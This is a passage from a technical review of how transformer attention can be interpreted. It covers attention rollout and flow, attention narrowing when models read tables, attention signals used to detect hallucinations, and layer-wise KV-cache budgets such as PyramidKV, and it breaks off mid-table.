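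In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues estimated how far this mixing goes in BERT. They used gradients to measure how strongly the vector at each position responds to each input token, and scaled the results to sum to 1. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12, the last. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. But at 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the position's own.

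A linear map trained to recover the original token from the vector in the last layer was right 93% of the time. A position can evidently keep a recognisable trace of its own token while most of its content comes from elsewhere.

Early layers seem to mix information mostly between neighbouring tokens. Researchers at Google DeepMind cut passages down to their last five tokens and compared the residual stream at the final token with the one from the full passage. The two were most alike in the earliest layers and diverged gradually over about the first ten. Some information from further back did reach the early layers. An early focus on nearby tokens would suit a model that has to combine "Beats" and "Music" into one name before it can look up facts about it.

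### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix W. To allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward, they average W with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

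Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. It treats each weight as the proportion of information passed on, multiplies the weights along every path from a position back to a word, and adds up the products.

This example uses an invented two-layer model with the tokens "Beats", "Music" and "by". Each cell shows the raw attention weight, then the value after averaging with the identity matrix I. "Beats" can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 in both layers, before and after averaging.

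| Attending position | To "Beats" | To "Music" | To "by" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Music", layer 1 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0 → 0 |
| "by", layer 1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| "by", layer 2 | 0.1 → 0.05 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.55 |

Three paths lead from "by" in layer 2 back to the word "Beats", through each of the three positions in between. Rollout gives

0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265

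Attention flow treats the same values as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from "by" to each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow to "Beats" is 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.55. In deeper models, paths share pipes, so a maximum-flow algorithm has to keep the total flow through each pipe within its capacity.

| Measure for "by" | "Beats" | "Music" | "by" |
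| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.44 |
| Attention flow | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The raw attention weight on "Music" is eight times the weight on "Beats". Rollout gives the two words almost equal weight because "Music" attended heavily to "Beats" in layer 1. Flow ranks "Beats" above "Music". Flow values don't sum to 1 because the method computes the maximum flow for each word separately.

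Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each measure with the effect of blanking out each word. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
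| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow were both much better than raw attention. But the advantage was tiny in a small version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout corrects for mixing, but it has the other faults of the attention weights it multiplies. If the value vector that "Music" takes from "Beats" in layer 1 is almost zero, almost nothing passes along that path, but rollout still adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the score for "Beats". It also counts a head that suppresses a name the same as one that copies it. Finally, rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, and it leaves out what the MLPs add, which in this case includes much of the model's information about Beats Music.

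The mask in a language model makes the problem worse because the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. With three tokens, 12 layers, and attention spread as evenly as the mask allows, rollout assigns 94% of the last position to the first token, whatever the text. Abnar and Zuidema tested models without a mask and warned that both methods would be biased towards initial tokens in models with one.

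*AtMan* (2023) applies rollout to such models anyway. On questions about a paragraph, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes its result as propagation under the rollout approximation, not as the way the model's vectors actually evolve.

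### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that many sets of attention weights can give a single head the same output. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights similarly preserved the output of a whole classifier, but in the film-review models only one score had to stay the same. Keeping a head's whole output the same is a stricter requirement, so alternative weights are guaranteed to exist only when the text is long.

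If a head's value vectors have d numbers and the text has N tokens, the attention weights can change in at least N − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the head's output. In BERT, d is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change in these directions generally keeps the weights valid.

Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, this eliminated the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers. Rollout multiplies raw weights, so it carries this part from layer to layer. Abnar and Zuidema, who introduced rollout, suggested using effective attention instead.

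The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because the model computed only one of these sets of weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argued about recurrent models. The theorem also applies only to long texts, so it gives no reason to doubt the weights for a prompt as short as "Beats Music is owned by", where mixing is the more serious problem.

### Whether the upper layers need attention

If the last token has already taken in the subject's information by the upper layers, damaging the earlier tokens there should do little harm. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) tested this on three 32-layer models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B). The models named capital cities, answered questions about a paragraph, and summarised news articles. A fourth model, Llemma 7B, did single-digit arithmetic such as "1+2+3=".

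They altered the vectors of all tokens before the current one in several ways. The table shows how much of the model they could apply each change to with little or no loss on two of the tasks.

| Intervention | Capital cities | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop updating the earlier tokens | About the top half | About the top half |
| Replace their vectors with random ones | About the top 30% | About the top 10% |
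| Skip attention altogether | About the top 30% | None: accuracy fell to chance |

In another test, they replaced the vectors for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those for "France" from a second prompt. If they did this in an early enough layer, the models answered "Paris". If they did it in the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome". This agrees well with Geva and colleagues, who found, using gradients, that the subject remains relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the network.

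The other two tasks gave less consistent results. On questions about a paragraph, Llama 2 tolerated every intervention from layer 27 onwards, while Mistral matched its normal performance only when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz stopped the updates after layer 30. On summarising, Yi tolerated all the interventions in its top layers, but Llama 2 and Mistral did noticeably worse with random vectors. So models could do without upper-layer attention on three of the four tasks, but only in some cases.

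Arithmetic was the exception. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that this is because every token in a sum matters. But they used a different model for this task, which may account for some of the difference.

Efficiency research supports a limited version of their conclusion. *Probe and Skip* (2026) reports that a model can stop updating almost all context tokens in its deep attention layers with little loss, but that it does much worse if it stops updating the last token. *Hopscotch* (2025) skips up to seven attention blocks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with an average loss of under 3%. That method learns which blocks to skip and rescales the remaining ones to compensate, so the result doesn't show that the original model didn't use the skipped blocks.

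### Facts that take two steps

Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires knowing that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The prompt names neither person. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for where each one appears inside the model by inserting vectors from this kind of prompt into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe what each vector represents.

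In Llama 2 7B, when the model answered correctly, the intermediate person first became readable at the last token of the song title, at layer 8.9 of 32 on average. The final answer became readable at the last token of the prompt, at layer 16.2. Three methods, including knockouts over seven-layer windows, detected information moving from the title to the last token in between, at around layer 13. If the song is "Imagine", an attention map of those layers might show attention to the title, but it wouldn't show that the information needed from that position is the intermediate person, John Lennon.

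This order may explain why models sometimes fail on such questions even when they can produce both facts separately. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that it passed through some layers again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so the result shows that more processing can help, but it doesn't provide a ready-made fix.

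*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar cause in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The model learned each fact individually but saw only some of them combined. It could answer a new two-step question if it had used the second fact as a second step in training. Otherwise it always failed, even though its lower layers had correctly identified the intermediate item. Its upper layers had learned to turn a finished answer into an output, not to look up another fact. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share parameters with the lower four, the model succeeded on every type of question they tested.

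This order can reverse on longer chains, with the final answer becoming readable before the first intermediate item. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate item at the subject at layer 5.6. They saw no such reversal on two-step questions. They suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including some likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them. Readability alone does not show that the model uses this early recall, but their interventions indicate that it influences the answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains.

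## Reading a table: from the whole table to one cell

The answer to a question about a table is often written in one of its cells, so an attention map can show attention reaching the answer. Wang, Qin and colleagues studied this in 16 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions. Attention was spread across the whole table in the early layers and concentrated on the relevant cells in the middle layers. This is the clearest published case of attention moving from a whole input to one item, but the study's evidence that this movement produces the answer is weaker.

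### From the whole medal table to "China"

Each prompt contained a system prompt, a table written out as text and a question. One table listed the figure skating medals at the Asian Winter Games. It had six columns (rank, nation, gold, silver, bronze and total) and eight rows, counting the header and a row of totals. China came first with 13 gold medals and Japan second with 7. None of the other four countries had more than 2.

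Llama 3.1 8B was given a table and asked, "which nation won the most gold medals?" In layer 0, the generated tokens attend broadly across the table. By layer 14, their attention is concentrated on the "China" cell and the "Gold" column header. In later layers, it spreads out slightly again.

The averages over all 2,000 questions follow a similar pattern. The table's share of attention is highest in the earliest layers, drops, rises to a second peak around layers 10 to 15, and then settles at a lower level. Attention entropy within the table falls to a minimum in the middle layers and then rises, which means attention narrows and then spreads out again. In larger models, the second peak comes deeper and entropy stays low over more layers.

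Wang and colleagues computed this entropy over the table's tokens only, so attention sinks in the system prompt cannot produce the dip. A sink inside the table, such as at a vertical bar between cells, could still cause it. The heatmaps make that less likely, but each one covers a single question.

Entropy was also barely related to accuracy when the table's format changed. It was much higher for tables in HTML than for the same tables in Markdown, probably because HTML needs more tokens for the same cells. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 58% of questions correctly with HTML and 57% with Markdown.

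The medal question is not an ideal example, because China is in the first row and has rank 1. A model that favoured the top of the table would also attend to "China". The heatmap also doesn't show how the model compared 13 with 7. The plots cover only the generated tokens, and the comparison could have happened earlier, at the question tokens, which come after the table and can attend to it. Most of the generated tokens are the brackets, quotation marks and field name of the JSON that the prompt asked for, rather than the answer "China".

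### Late contributions

The table's value-weighted contribution peaks near the last layers, well past the layers where attention is narrowest. The system prompt receives a large share of the attention, but its contribution stays low throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers find the relevant cells and the late layers amplify what those cells contain.

The prediction also forms late. With the logit lens, the top five tokens start to overlap with the final top five at about layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and about layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The narrowing therefore comes at least ten layers before this overlap begins.

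### Hiding the table from a quarter of the layers

To test whether the models need this attention, Wang and colleagues divided the layers of five models into quarters and set all attention to the table to zero in one quarter at a time. Masking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. TAMA, a Llama-based model fine-tuned on tables, lost 58.8 points with the first quarter masked, 56.3 with the second and only 6.5 with the last. The Qwen-based models' accuracy fell sharply whichever quarter was masked.

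Wang and colleagues call the whole pattern "functionally essential". Their results show that the models have to read the table in those layers, but not that the narrowing selects the answer. In a 32-layer Llama model, the layers with the lowest entropy are in the second quarter. Masking that quarter removes the narrowing, but also everything else the model does with the table there.

Masking the first quarter of the layers, where attention is still broad, hurt TAMA's performance slightly more. The mask covered attention to all table tokens, presumably including attention from one cell to another. If so, the early layers could not connect "13" with "China" and "Gold", and the middle layers would have no useful information to retrieve, however narrow their attention.

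The difference between model families also casts some doubt on the claim. All 16 models showed the three phases, but the Llama models could nearly do without the table in the last quarter of their layers, while the Qwen models still needed it. Models with similar depth profiles can evidently use attention quite differently. In the Llama models, the table's contribution is largest in the layers where the models need it least, so the late amplification may not matter much for the answer. This fits Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that models can often do without attention in their upper layers.

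### The 200 lookup questions

For 200 lookup questions, Wang and colleagues also listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where the listed cells matched the model's response | 53.0% | 43.9% |
| Accuracy when the list included the correct cell | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Share of errors where the list missed the correct cell | 52.8% | 74.4% |

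The medal table has 48 cells, counting the header, so 20 cells picked at random would include "China" 42% of the time. This chance rate depends on the size of the table. In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted tables from one of the same datasets by size. A random list of 20 would include a given cell 33% to 74% of the time in the smallest quarter of tables, which had 27 to 60 cells, and at most 12% of the time in the largest quarter, which had 173 to 2,379. The 53.0% for Llama is probably better than chance, but we can't tell by how much without the sizes of the 200 tables.

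Wang and colleagues also do not report accuracy when the list missed the correct cell, which is needed to assess the link between attention and accuracy. Their other numbers allow a rough estimate. If the list included the correct cell as often as it matched the response, Llama's accuracy was about 57% when the list missed the correct cell, compared with 65.6% when the list included it. For Qwen, accuracy was about 35%, compared with 71.2%. The estimate is sensitive to that assumption. If Llama's list included the correct cell 60% of the time, its estimate falls from 57% to 42%.

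Table size alone could produce some of this link. In a larger table, the correct cell is less likely to be among any given 20 cells, and the question is also harder. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, a comparison system built on ordinary language models got 81.6% right on the smallest tables and 68.9% on the largest.

Accuracy can also rise while attention to the table falls. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 57% to 62% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. But in the middle-to-late layers, the final answer's tokens directed a slightly smaller share of their attention to the table than in direct answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning already contained what the model needed from the table.

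### How well attention picks out relevant cells

The lookup test has no chance baseline, but Kwok and colleagues provide one for other models. They had people check which cells were relevant to 1,600 questions, then measured how well attention ranked those cells above the rest. For two Qwen3 models, the AUC was 0.62 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. On 20 of the questions, they also compared the relevant cells with random sets of equal size. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the relevant cells received 11.9% of the attention to the table and the random sets received 7.9%.

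Attention favours the relevant cells by a factor of 1.5, but most of it goes elsewhere. At least some of these measurements come from the last four layers, where Wang and colleagues found that attention spreads out again. Attention in the middle layers may favour the relevant cells more strongly.

The ranking also depends on the order of the rows, although this order is irrelevant to most questions. Kwok and colleagues put the rows of each table in five different orders. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUC was on average 0.31 higher for the best order than for the worst.

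*The Power of Order* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which an algorithm searched for an order of rows and columns that would make Llama 3.1 8B fail. The model was asked which sports competition had the largest average attendance. With the original table, the middle layers gave the correct competition's cell an attention weight of 0.0149, and the model answered correctly. With the reordered table, the weight was 0.0032, and the model never reached an answer.

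The model may have found the right cell, even though this looks like a search that went to the wrong ones. With the reordered table, the model first copied out many of the rows, so attention averaged over its output would be spread across those rows anyway. The response broke off at "62", the first digits of the correct attendance figure, 62,202.

### An experiment on the narrowing itself

A better test would leave the table readable in every layer and change only how the middle layers divide their attention within it. For example, it could keep the total attention on the table in layers 10 to 15 unchanged but spread it equally over the table's tokens. If accuracy did not drop, the model would not need the narrowing.

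*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a model that predicts a number for a new table row from example rows, rather than on a language model. The experiment replaced the attention between rows with equal weights in one layer at a time and measured R², the share of the variation in the true numbers that the predictions account for. Selective attention was essential only near the start. Equal weights in layer 0 reduced R² from 0.805 to 0.03, and equal weights in layer 1 reduced it to 0.19. For every layer from 3 onwards, R² stayed at 0.64 or higher.

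Equal weights might harm a language model simply because they are unfamiliar. A more specific test would use a second table in which China and Japan have swapped their gold medal counts, so that the right answer is "Japan". The experimenter would run both prompts, then rerun the original with the attention weights from the second in layers 10 to 15 only, at the tokens that produce the answer. The value vectors would still come from the original table. (The two counts have to take up the same number of tokens, or the positions would not line up.)

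If the model now answered "Japan", the attention in those layers would determine the answer. If it still answered "China", either the answer was determined elsewhere or other layers could make up for the change. Swapping the bronze counts instead would be a control, because it should not affect the answer.

Kwok and colleagues propose instead removing or replacing the relevant cells and measuring the change in accuracy. That would show whether the answer depends on those cells, but it changes the input and would not establish what the attention does.

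### From punctuation to content words

Blocking attention to one type of token is more selective than hiding a whole table. In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for short factual questions. They divided the tokens of each question into punctuation, content words such as "sport" and "Japan", and function words such as "the", and measured how much attention each type received from the first token of the answer in Llama 2 7B.

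As with "Beats Music", the answer is not in the prompt. Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0 to 4. Attention then shifted towards content words in layers 5 to 16, away from them in layers 17 to 27, and back in the last four layers. As with tables, the profile changes direction more than once. The punctuation group includes the start-of-text token, which is an attention sink, so the early peak does not mean the model was attending to commas and question marks.

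When asked for the most popular sport in Japan, the model answered "Baseball". When Wu and colleagues blocked attention to punctuation in the early layers and to content words in the middle layers, it answered "Sumo". They also tested each type of token at each depth on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Blocking did the most damage in the early layers. Function words hardly mattered, and punctuation mattered more than content words. Wu and colleagues suspect that punctuation mattered more because the start-of-text token was blocked too.

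They used the damaged model to improve the normal one. Each possible next token gets the score

(1 + α) log p_normal − log p_blocked

where p_normal and p_blocked are its probabilities in the two runs and α sets how much the normal run counts. Suppose "Baseball" has a probability of 0.5 normally and 0.2 with attention blocked, while "Sumo" has 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 1, the ratio between them rises from 0.5/0.3, about 1.7, to (0.5²/0.2)/(0.3²/0.6), about 8.3. The method penalises answers that become more likely when the model cannot read the question properly.

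The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Normal decoding scored 34.2%.

| Layers with blocked attention | Content words blocked | Punctuation blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 36.2% |
| 5–16 | 37.7% | 32.3% |
| 17–27 | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| 28–31 | 29.2% | 25.8% |
| All | 33.7% | 29.8% |

The method worked best for each type of token in the layers where the profile had suggested it would, which is some evidence that the profile reflects a real division of labour. But on another score from the same benchmark, blocking punctuation beat blocking content words in layers 5 to 16 as well (64.2 against 62.9). The method also works only if blocking makes the model wrong in a plausible way, because an answer from a model that has broken down is no use as a contrast. So the layers where the method works best are not necessarily the ones where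 the model most depends on those words.

### Attention patterns as predictors of errors

Wang and colleagues suggest using misplaced attention in the middle layers to detect wrong answers. This can work even if the misplaced attention did not cause the errors, as long as attention differs between right and wrong answers.

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention was from an equal spread:

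divergence = log N − H

where N is the number of tokens the head can attend to and H is its attention entropy. A simple classifier then predicted from these values whether the answer was correct. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, its AUC was about 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on trivia and 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that combine several facts.

The differences between right and wrong answers were largest in the middle layers, as one might expect from the table study. But extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. If concentration meant that the model had found what it needed, it should have been more common in right answers.

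Some of the signal was present before the model wrote anything. Attention within the prompt alone gave an AUC of 0.77 on trivia, compared with 0.87 for attention from the answer. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting hard questions, which would lead to both unusual attention and wrong answers. Leaving the 50 most useful heads out of the classifier's input did not reduce its AUC, so the signal does not depend on a few heads. The language model itself kept all its heads, and Van Dijk states that the work does not establish a causal relationship.

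Other detectors may depend on attention sinks rather than attention to the evidence. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, show mathematically that several earlier methods implicitly measure sinks. Their own classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors. Unlike the separators in BERT, these sinks can add a good deal to a head's output. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention during false answers varies from model to model, and that simple measures of attention are not enough to characterise false answers.

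A model can also be wrong while attending heavily to the right part of its input. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that wrongly answers "Yes" when asked about an image. Its attention to the image stayed high while the wrong answer formed, and peaked at the layer that produced it. Total attention to the image could not have revealed this error, just as total attention to a table would not reveal that a model had read the wrong row.

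Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, went further and intervened on the heads that their classifier used to predict whether a model had completed code correctly. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code-completion models, on tasks such as filling in a missing name, number or bracket in a Java program. An image-recognition network sorted each head's attention maps into groups of similar patterns. The classifier used these groups to make its predictions and was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, on data where half the completions were correct.

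They then scored each head by how strongly its pattern pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect", and zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads in each direction. They tested this on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. The best result was for predicting the end of a line, where zeroing a few heads gave a net gain of 271 correct completions, or 13.6 percentage points. The gain might be smaller in ordinary use if the model is usually right, because there would be fewer errors to correct and more correct completions to lose.

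Removing a few heads could raise accuracy, whether the classifier had marked them as helpful or harmful, and removing many of either kind destroyed it. If the classifier had labeled the heads correctly, removing the two kinds should have had opposite effects. On two of the tasks, the smallest model, which has 720 heads, stopped producing any correct completions after 100 to 400 removals. Removing heads at random caused only a gradual decline. The classifier had therefore found heads that matter, but its scores did not show what those heads do. Katzy and colleagues describe their method as a way to find patterns rather than explain them, and suggest using it to choose which heads to study in detail.

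## Long documents: what averaging over heads shows and hides

In the table study, attention narrowed in the middle layers and then spread out again. For prompts with several documents, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidKV*, described a narrowing that continues into the upper layers, which they called "pyramidal information funneling". They built a memory-saving method on this pattern. Because later studies often test the method, the pattern can look better established than it is.

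### One question and six layers

Cai and colleagues asked a Llama model to answer a question from several documents. They plotted the attention in layers 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, averaged over all the heads in each layer. In layer 0, attention was close to uniform over the whole prompt. In layers 6 to 18, tokens attended mostly to tokens in the same document, which appears on the map as triangles along the diagonal. In layers 24 and 30, a few tokens received most of the attention. Cai and colleagues concluded that the model first gathers information from the whole prompt, then combines it within each document, and finally collects the information needed for the answer in a few key tokens.

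The evidence for Llama comes from a single question. An appendix shows the same six layers for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, also with one question each. Cai and colleagues take these results as support for a universal pattern.

They also identify the key tokens in the upper layers as attention sinks, which attract attention regardless of their meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that these tokens hold the essential information. However, some of them appear at regular intervals through the prompt rather than at its start, so they could contain information copied from the text before them. Attention weights can't show whether they do. Testing this would require measuring value-weighted contributions or knocking out those tokens.

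The sinks also appear surprisingly late, given that Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B attends heavily to the first token in every layer after the first two. The sinks may have been there in layers 6 and 12 too, since a column one token wide is easy to miss in a heatmap of thousands of tokens.

The triangles show how the model processes the documents. If the question comes after the documents, the document tokens cannot attend to it, so their rows cannot show a search for the answer. Only the rows from the question onwards can, and they form a thin strip at the bottom of the map.

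### A memory budget in the shape of a pyramid

A model's KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up more than 50 GB. SnapKV, an earlier method, shrinks the cache by keeping the same number of entries in every layer. It keeps the entries that get the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt.

Cai and colleagues select entries in much the same way but give the lower layers more of them. If layers keep k entries on average, the budgets are

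top layer: k/β  bottom layer: 2k − k/β

and the layers in between lie on a straight line. With k = 64 and their setting of β = 20, the bottom layer keeps about 125 entries and the top layer about 3. Each head picks its own entries, so the averaged maps influence only how many a layer may keep.

They tested the method on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B with 64 entries per layer. The first three tasks are multi-document questions, the kind on which Cai and colleagues had seen the pattern.

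| Task | Full cache | SnapKV | PyramidKV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 45.55 | 37.34 | 35.12 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 35.87 | 28.35 | 23.76 |
| MuSiQue | 22.35 | 18.17 | 16.17 |
| TREC (classifying questions from examples) | 73.00 | 38.50 | 58.00 |
| Average of 16 tasks | 41.46 | 33.05 | 34.76 |

PyramidKV won on average but lost on all three multi-document tasks. TREC alone accounts for 1.2 of its 1.7-point lead. Cai and colleagues say the tasks where their method does worse are mostly saturated, but SnapKV was still 4 to 8 points below the full cache on all three, so there was plenty of room to improve. On Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, PyramidKV won two of the three.

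They also tried setting each layer's budget from its measured attention entropy, giving more entries to layers where attention was more spread out. This scored 32.71, lower than the straight-line budgets and slightly lower than SnapKV's equal budgets. The result counts against the idea that the method works because it follows the shape of attention.

PyramidKV's scores also depend on how many final prompt tokens it always keeps. At 128 entries per layer, raising that number from 8 to 48 lowered its average from 37.3 to 35.2 and its TREC score from 66.5 to 44.5. These drops are about as large as its lead over SnapKV, so a fair comparison would need the same setting for both methods.

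The results are still some evidence that upper layers need fewer tokens than lower ones, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments also suggested. But a good score with a small cache doesn't show why an upper layer needs few entries. Its attention may have narrowed to the tokens that contain the answer, or most of its heads may be inactive and need only a sink to attend to.

The method also can't test the earlier stages of the funnel. It discards entries only after the model has processed the whole prompt with ordinary attention, and by then every layer has attended to the full documents.

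### Other tasks and longer answers

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DynamicKV*, checked whether the same shape suits every task. They ranked tokens from all layers of a Llama model together by the attention they received from the most recent tokens, then counted how many of the top-ranked tokens came from each layer. For code completion, many came from the early layers and many from the last three, so the distribution was not a pyramid. For synthetic tasks, more came from the early layers, and the distributions for summarising and document questions were different again.

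Their method sets the budgets separately for each prompt. With 512 entries per layer on Llama 3 8B, it averaged 40.73 on LongBench, against 40.30 for SnapKV and 40.18 for PyramidKV. At this cache size, the pyramid was slightly worse than equal budgets on average and about a point worse on both code tasks, as one would expect if the last layers need more entries for code.

The differences are much larger when the model writes a long answer. In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) tested cache methods on problems with short prompts and up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, for an ordinary Llama model and for one that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. SnapKV-D is a version of SnapKV that updates its selection of tokens after every 128 generated tokens. H2O keeps recent tokens and those with the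 most accumulated attention. StreamingLLM, Xiao and colleagues' method, keeps the first few tokens and the latest ones.

| Method | Reasoning model, 128 entries | Reasoning model, 512 entries | Ordinary model, 128 entries | Ordinary model, 512 entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SnapKV-D | 72% | 72% | 53% | 53% |
| H2O | 37% | 61% | 63% | 83% |
| StreamingLLM | 6% | 56% | 26% | 87% |
| PyramidKV | 1% | 22% | 3% | 79% |
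| Full cache | 70% | 70% | 88% | 88% |

PyramidKV did very poorly on the reasoning model, worse than a method that doesn't use attention. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, it solved none at any cache size, while SnapKV-D solved 41% to 44%. But on the ordinary model with 512 cache entries, PyramidKV scored well above SnapKV-D.

One likely cause is the top layer's tiny budget. With an average of 128 entries per layer, the formula gives the top layer about 6, which may be too few when each step of a calculation depends on several earlier ones. But PyramidKV and SnapKV-D also used different window sizes, so the pyramid may not explain the whole gap. At the least, the narrowing that Cai and colleagues saw on one question is a poor guide to how many entries each layer needs while a model reasons.

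### Averaging over heads

Suppose a layer has four heads, and each puts all its attention on a different one of four tokens. The average map gives every token a weight of 0.25, so the layer appears to attend to all four equally, although no head does.

Entropy shows the size of this error. Write a₁ to aₘ for the attention weights of m heads and ā for their average. Then

H(ā) = average of H(aₕ) + average of KL(aₕ‖ā)

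The first term measures how widely the heads spread their attention, and the second measures how much their attention differs. In the example, the first is 0 and the second is log 4, about 1.39, so differences between heads account for all the entropy in the average map. For two heads, the second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Jain and Wallace used to compare sets of weights. If the entropy of the averaged map falls from one layer to the next, the heads in the later layer may each attend more narrowly, or their attention may just be more similar, as it would be if they were all switched off and attending to the same sink.

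Averaging over narrowly focused heads can't fully explain the even attention that Cai and colleagues report in layer 0. If 32 heads each attended to a single token, their average would cover at most 32 tokens and have an entropy of at most log 32, about 3.5. An even spread over 5,000 tokens has an entropy of about 8.5. If the map really was that even, some of the heads must have spread their attention widely.

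Heads can become more selective while their average becomes broader. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) trained an image model so that its heads specialised in different parts of the picture. Most heads in the original model attended to the centre. After the new training, different heads attended to different places, and their average covered a wider area.

Averaging can also hide a few heads that do most of the work. Take a layer of 32 heads in which two give the target 0.90 of their attention and the other thirty give it 0.01:

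(2 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.07

Suppose two of a layer's 32 heads put nearly all their attention on the target, and the target averages 0.07 over all the heads. The average would be the same if every head gave the target 0.07. If the other thirty heads each give 0.90 to the first token, and the two useful heads give it 0.05, the first token averages 0.85. The averaged map then shows a strong sink at the first token and a faint mark at the target, even though two heads attend almost entirely to the target. Such cases do occur in long documents, where a few retrieval heads fetch the needed passage.

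Average attention to the target can rise while the useful heads attend to it less. Suppose that on a harder prompt the two useful heads drop to 0.50 while the other thirty rise to 0.05. The average goes up from 0.066 to 0.078. If the answer depends on the two useful heads, the model is more likely to fail on the harder prompt, even though average attention to the target is higher.

Averaging also hides differences between heads with opposite effects. In the Mary and John sentence, averaging over the heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small combines the attention of head 10.0, which copies "Mary", with that of head 10.7, which suppresses "Mary".

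Looking only at the most sharply focused heads may not avoid these problems. *Sparse Growing Transformer* reports that in Qwen3-0.6B, the heads with consistently low entropy mostly behave like attention sinks. The high-entropy heads picked out evidence scattered across the prompt, and switching them off did the most damage. A layer with low average entropy in that model may therefore just have more idle heads.

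### Averaging over questions and generated tokens

Plotting more than one question would strengthen the evidence for the funnel, but averaging the questions could create a funnel that none of them has. In an invented example with five questions, entropy drops suddenly from 3 to 1 for each question. In the same layer, the weight on the answer jumps from 0.05 to 0.60, and then it falls back. This happens at layer 10 for the first question, layer 11 for the second, and so on up to layer 14.

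| Layer | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
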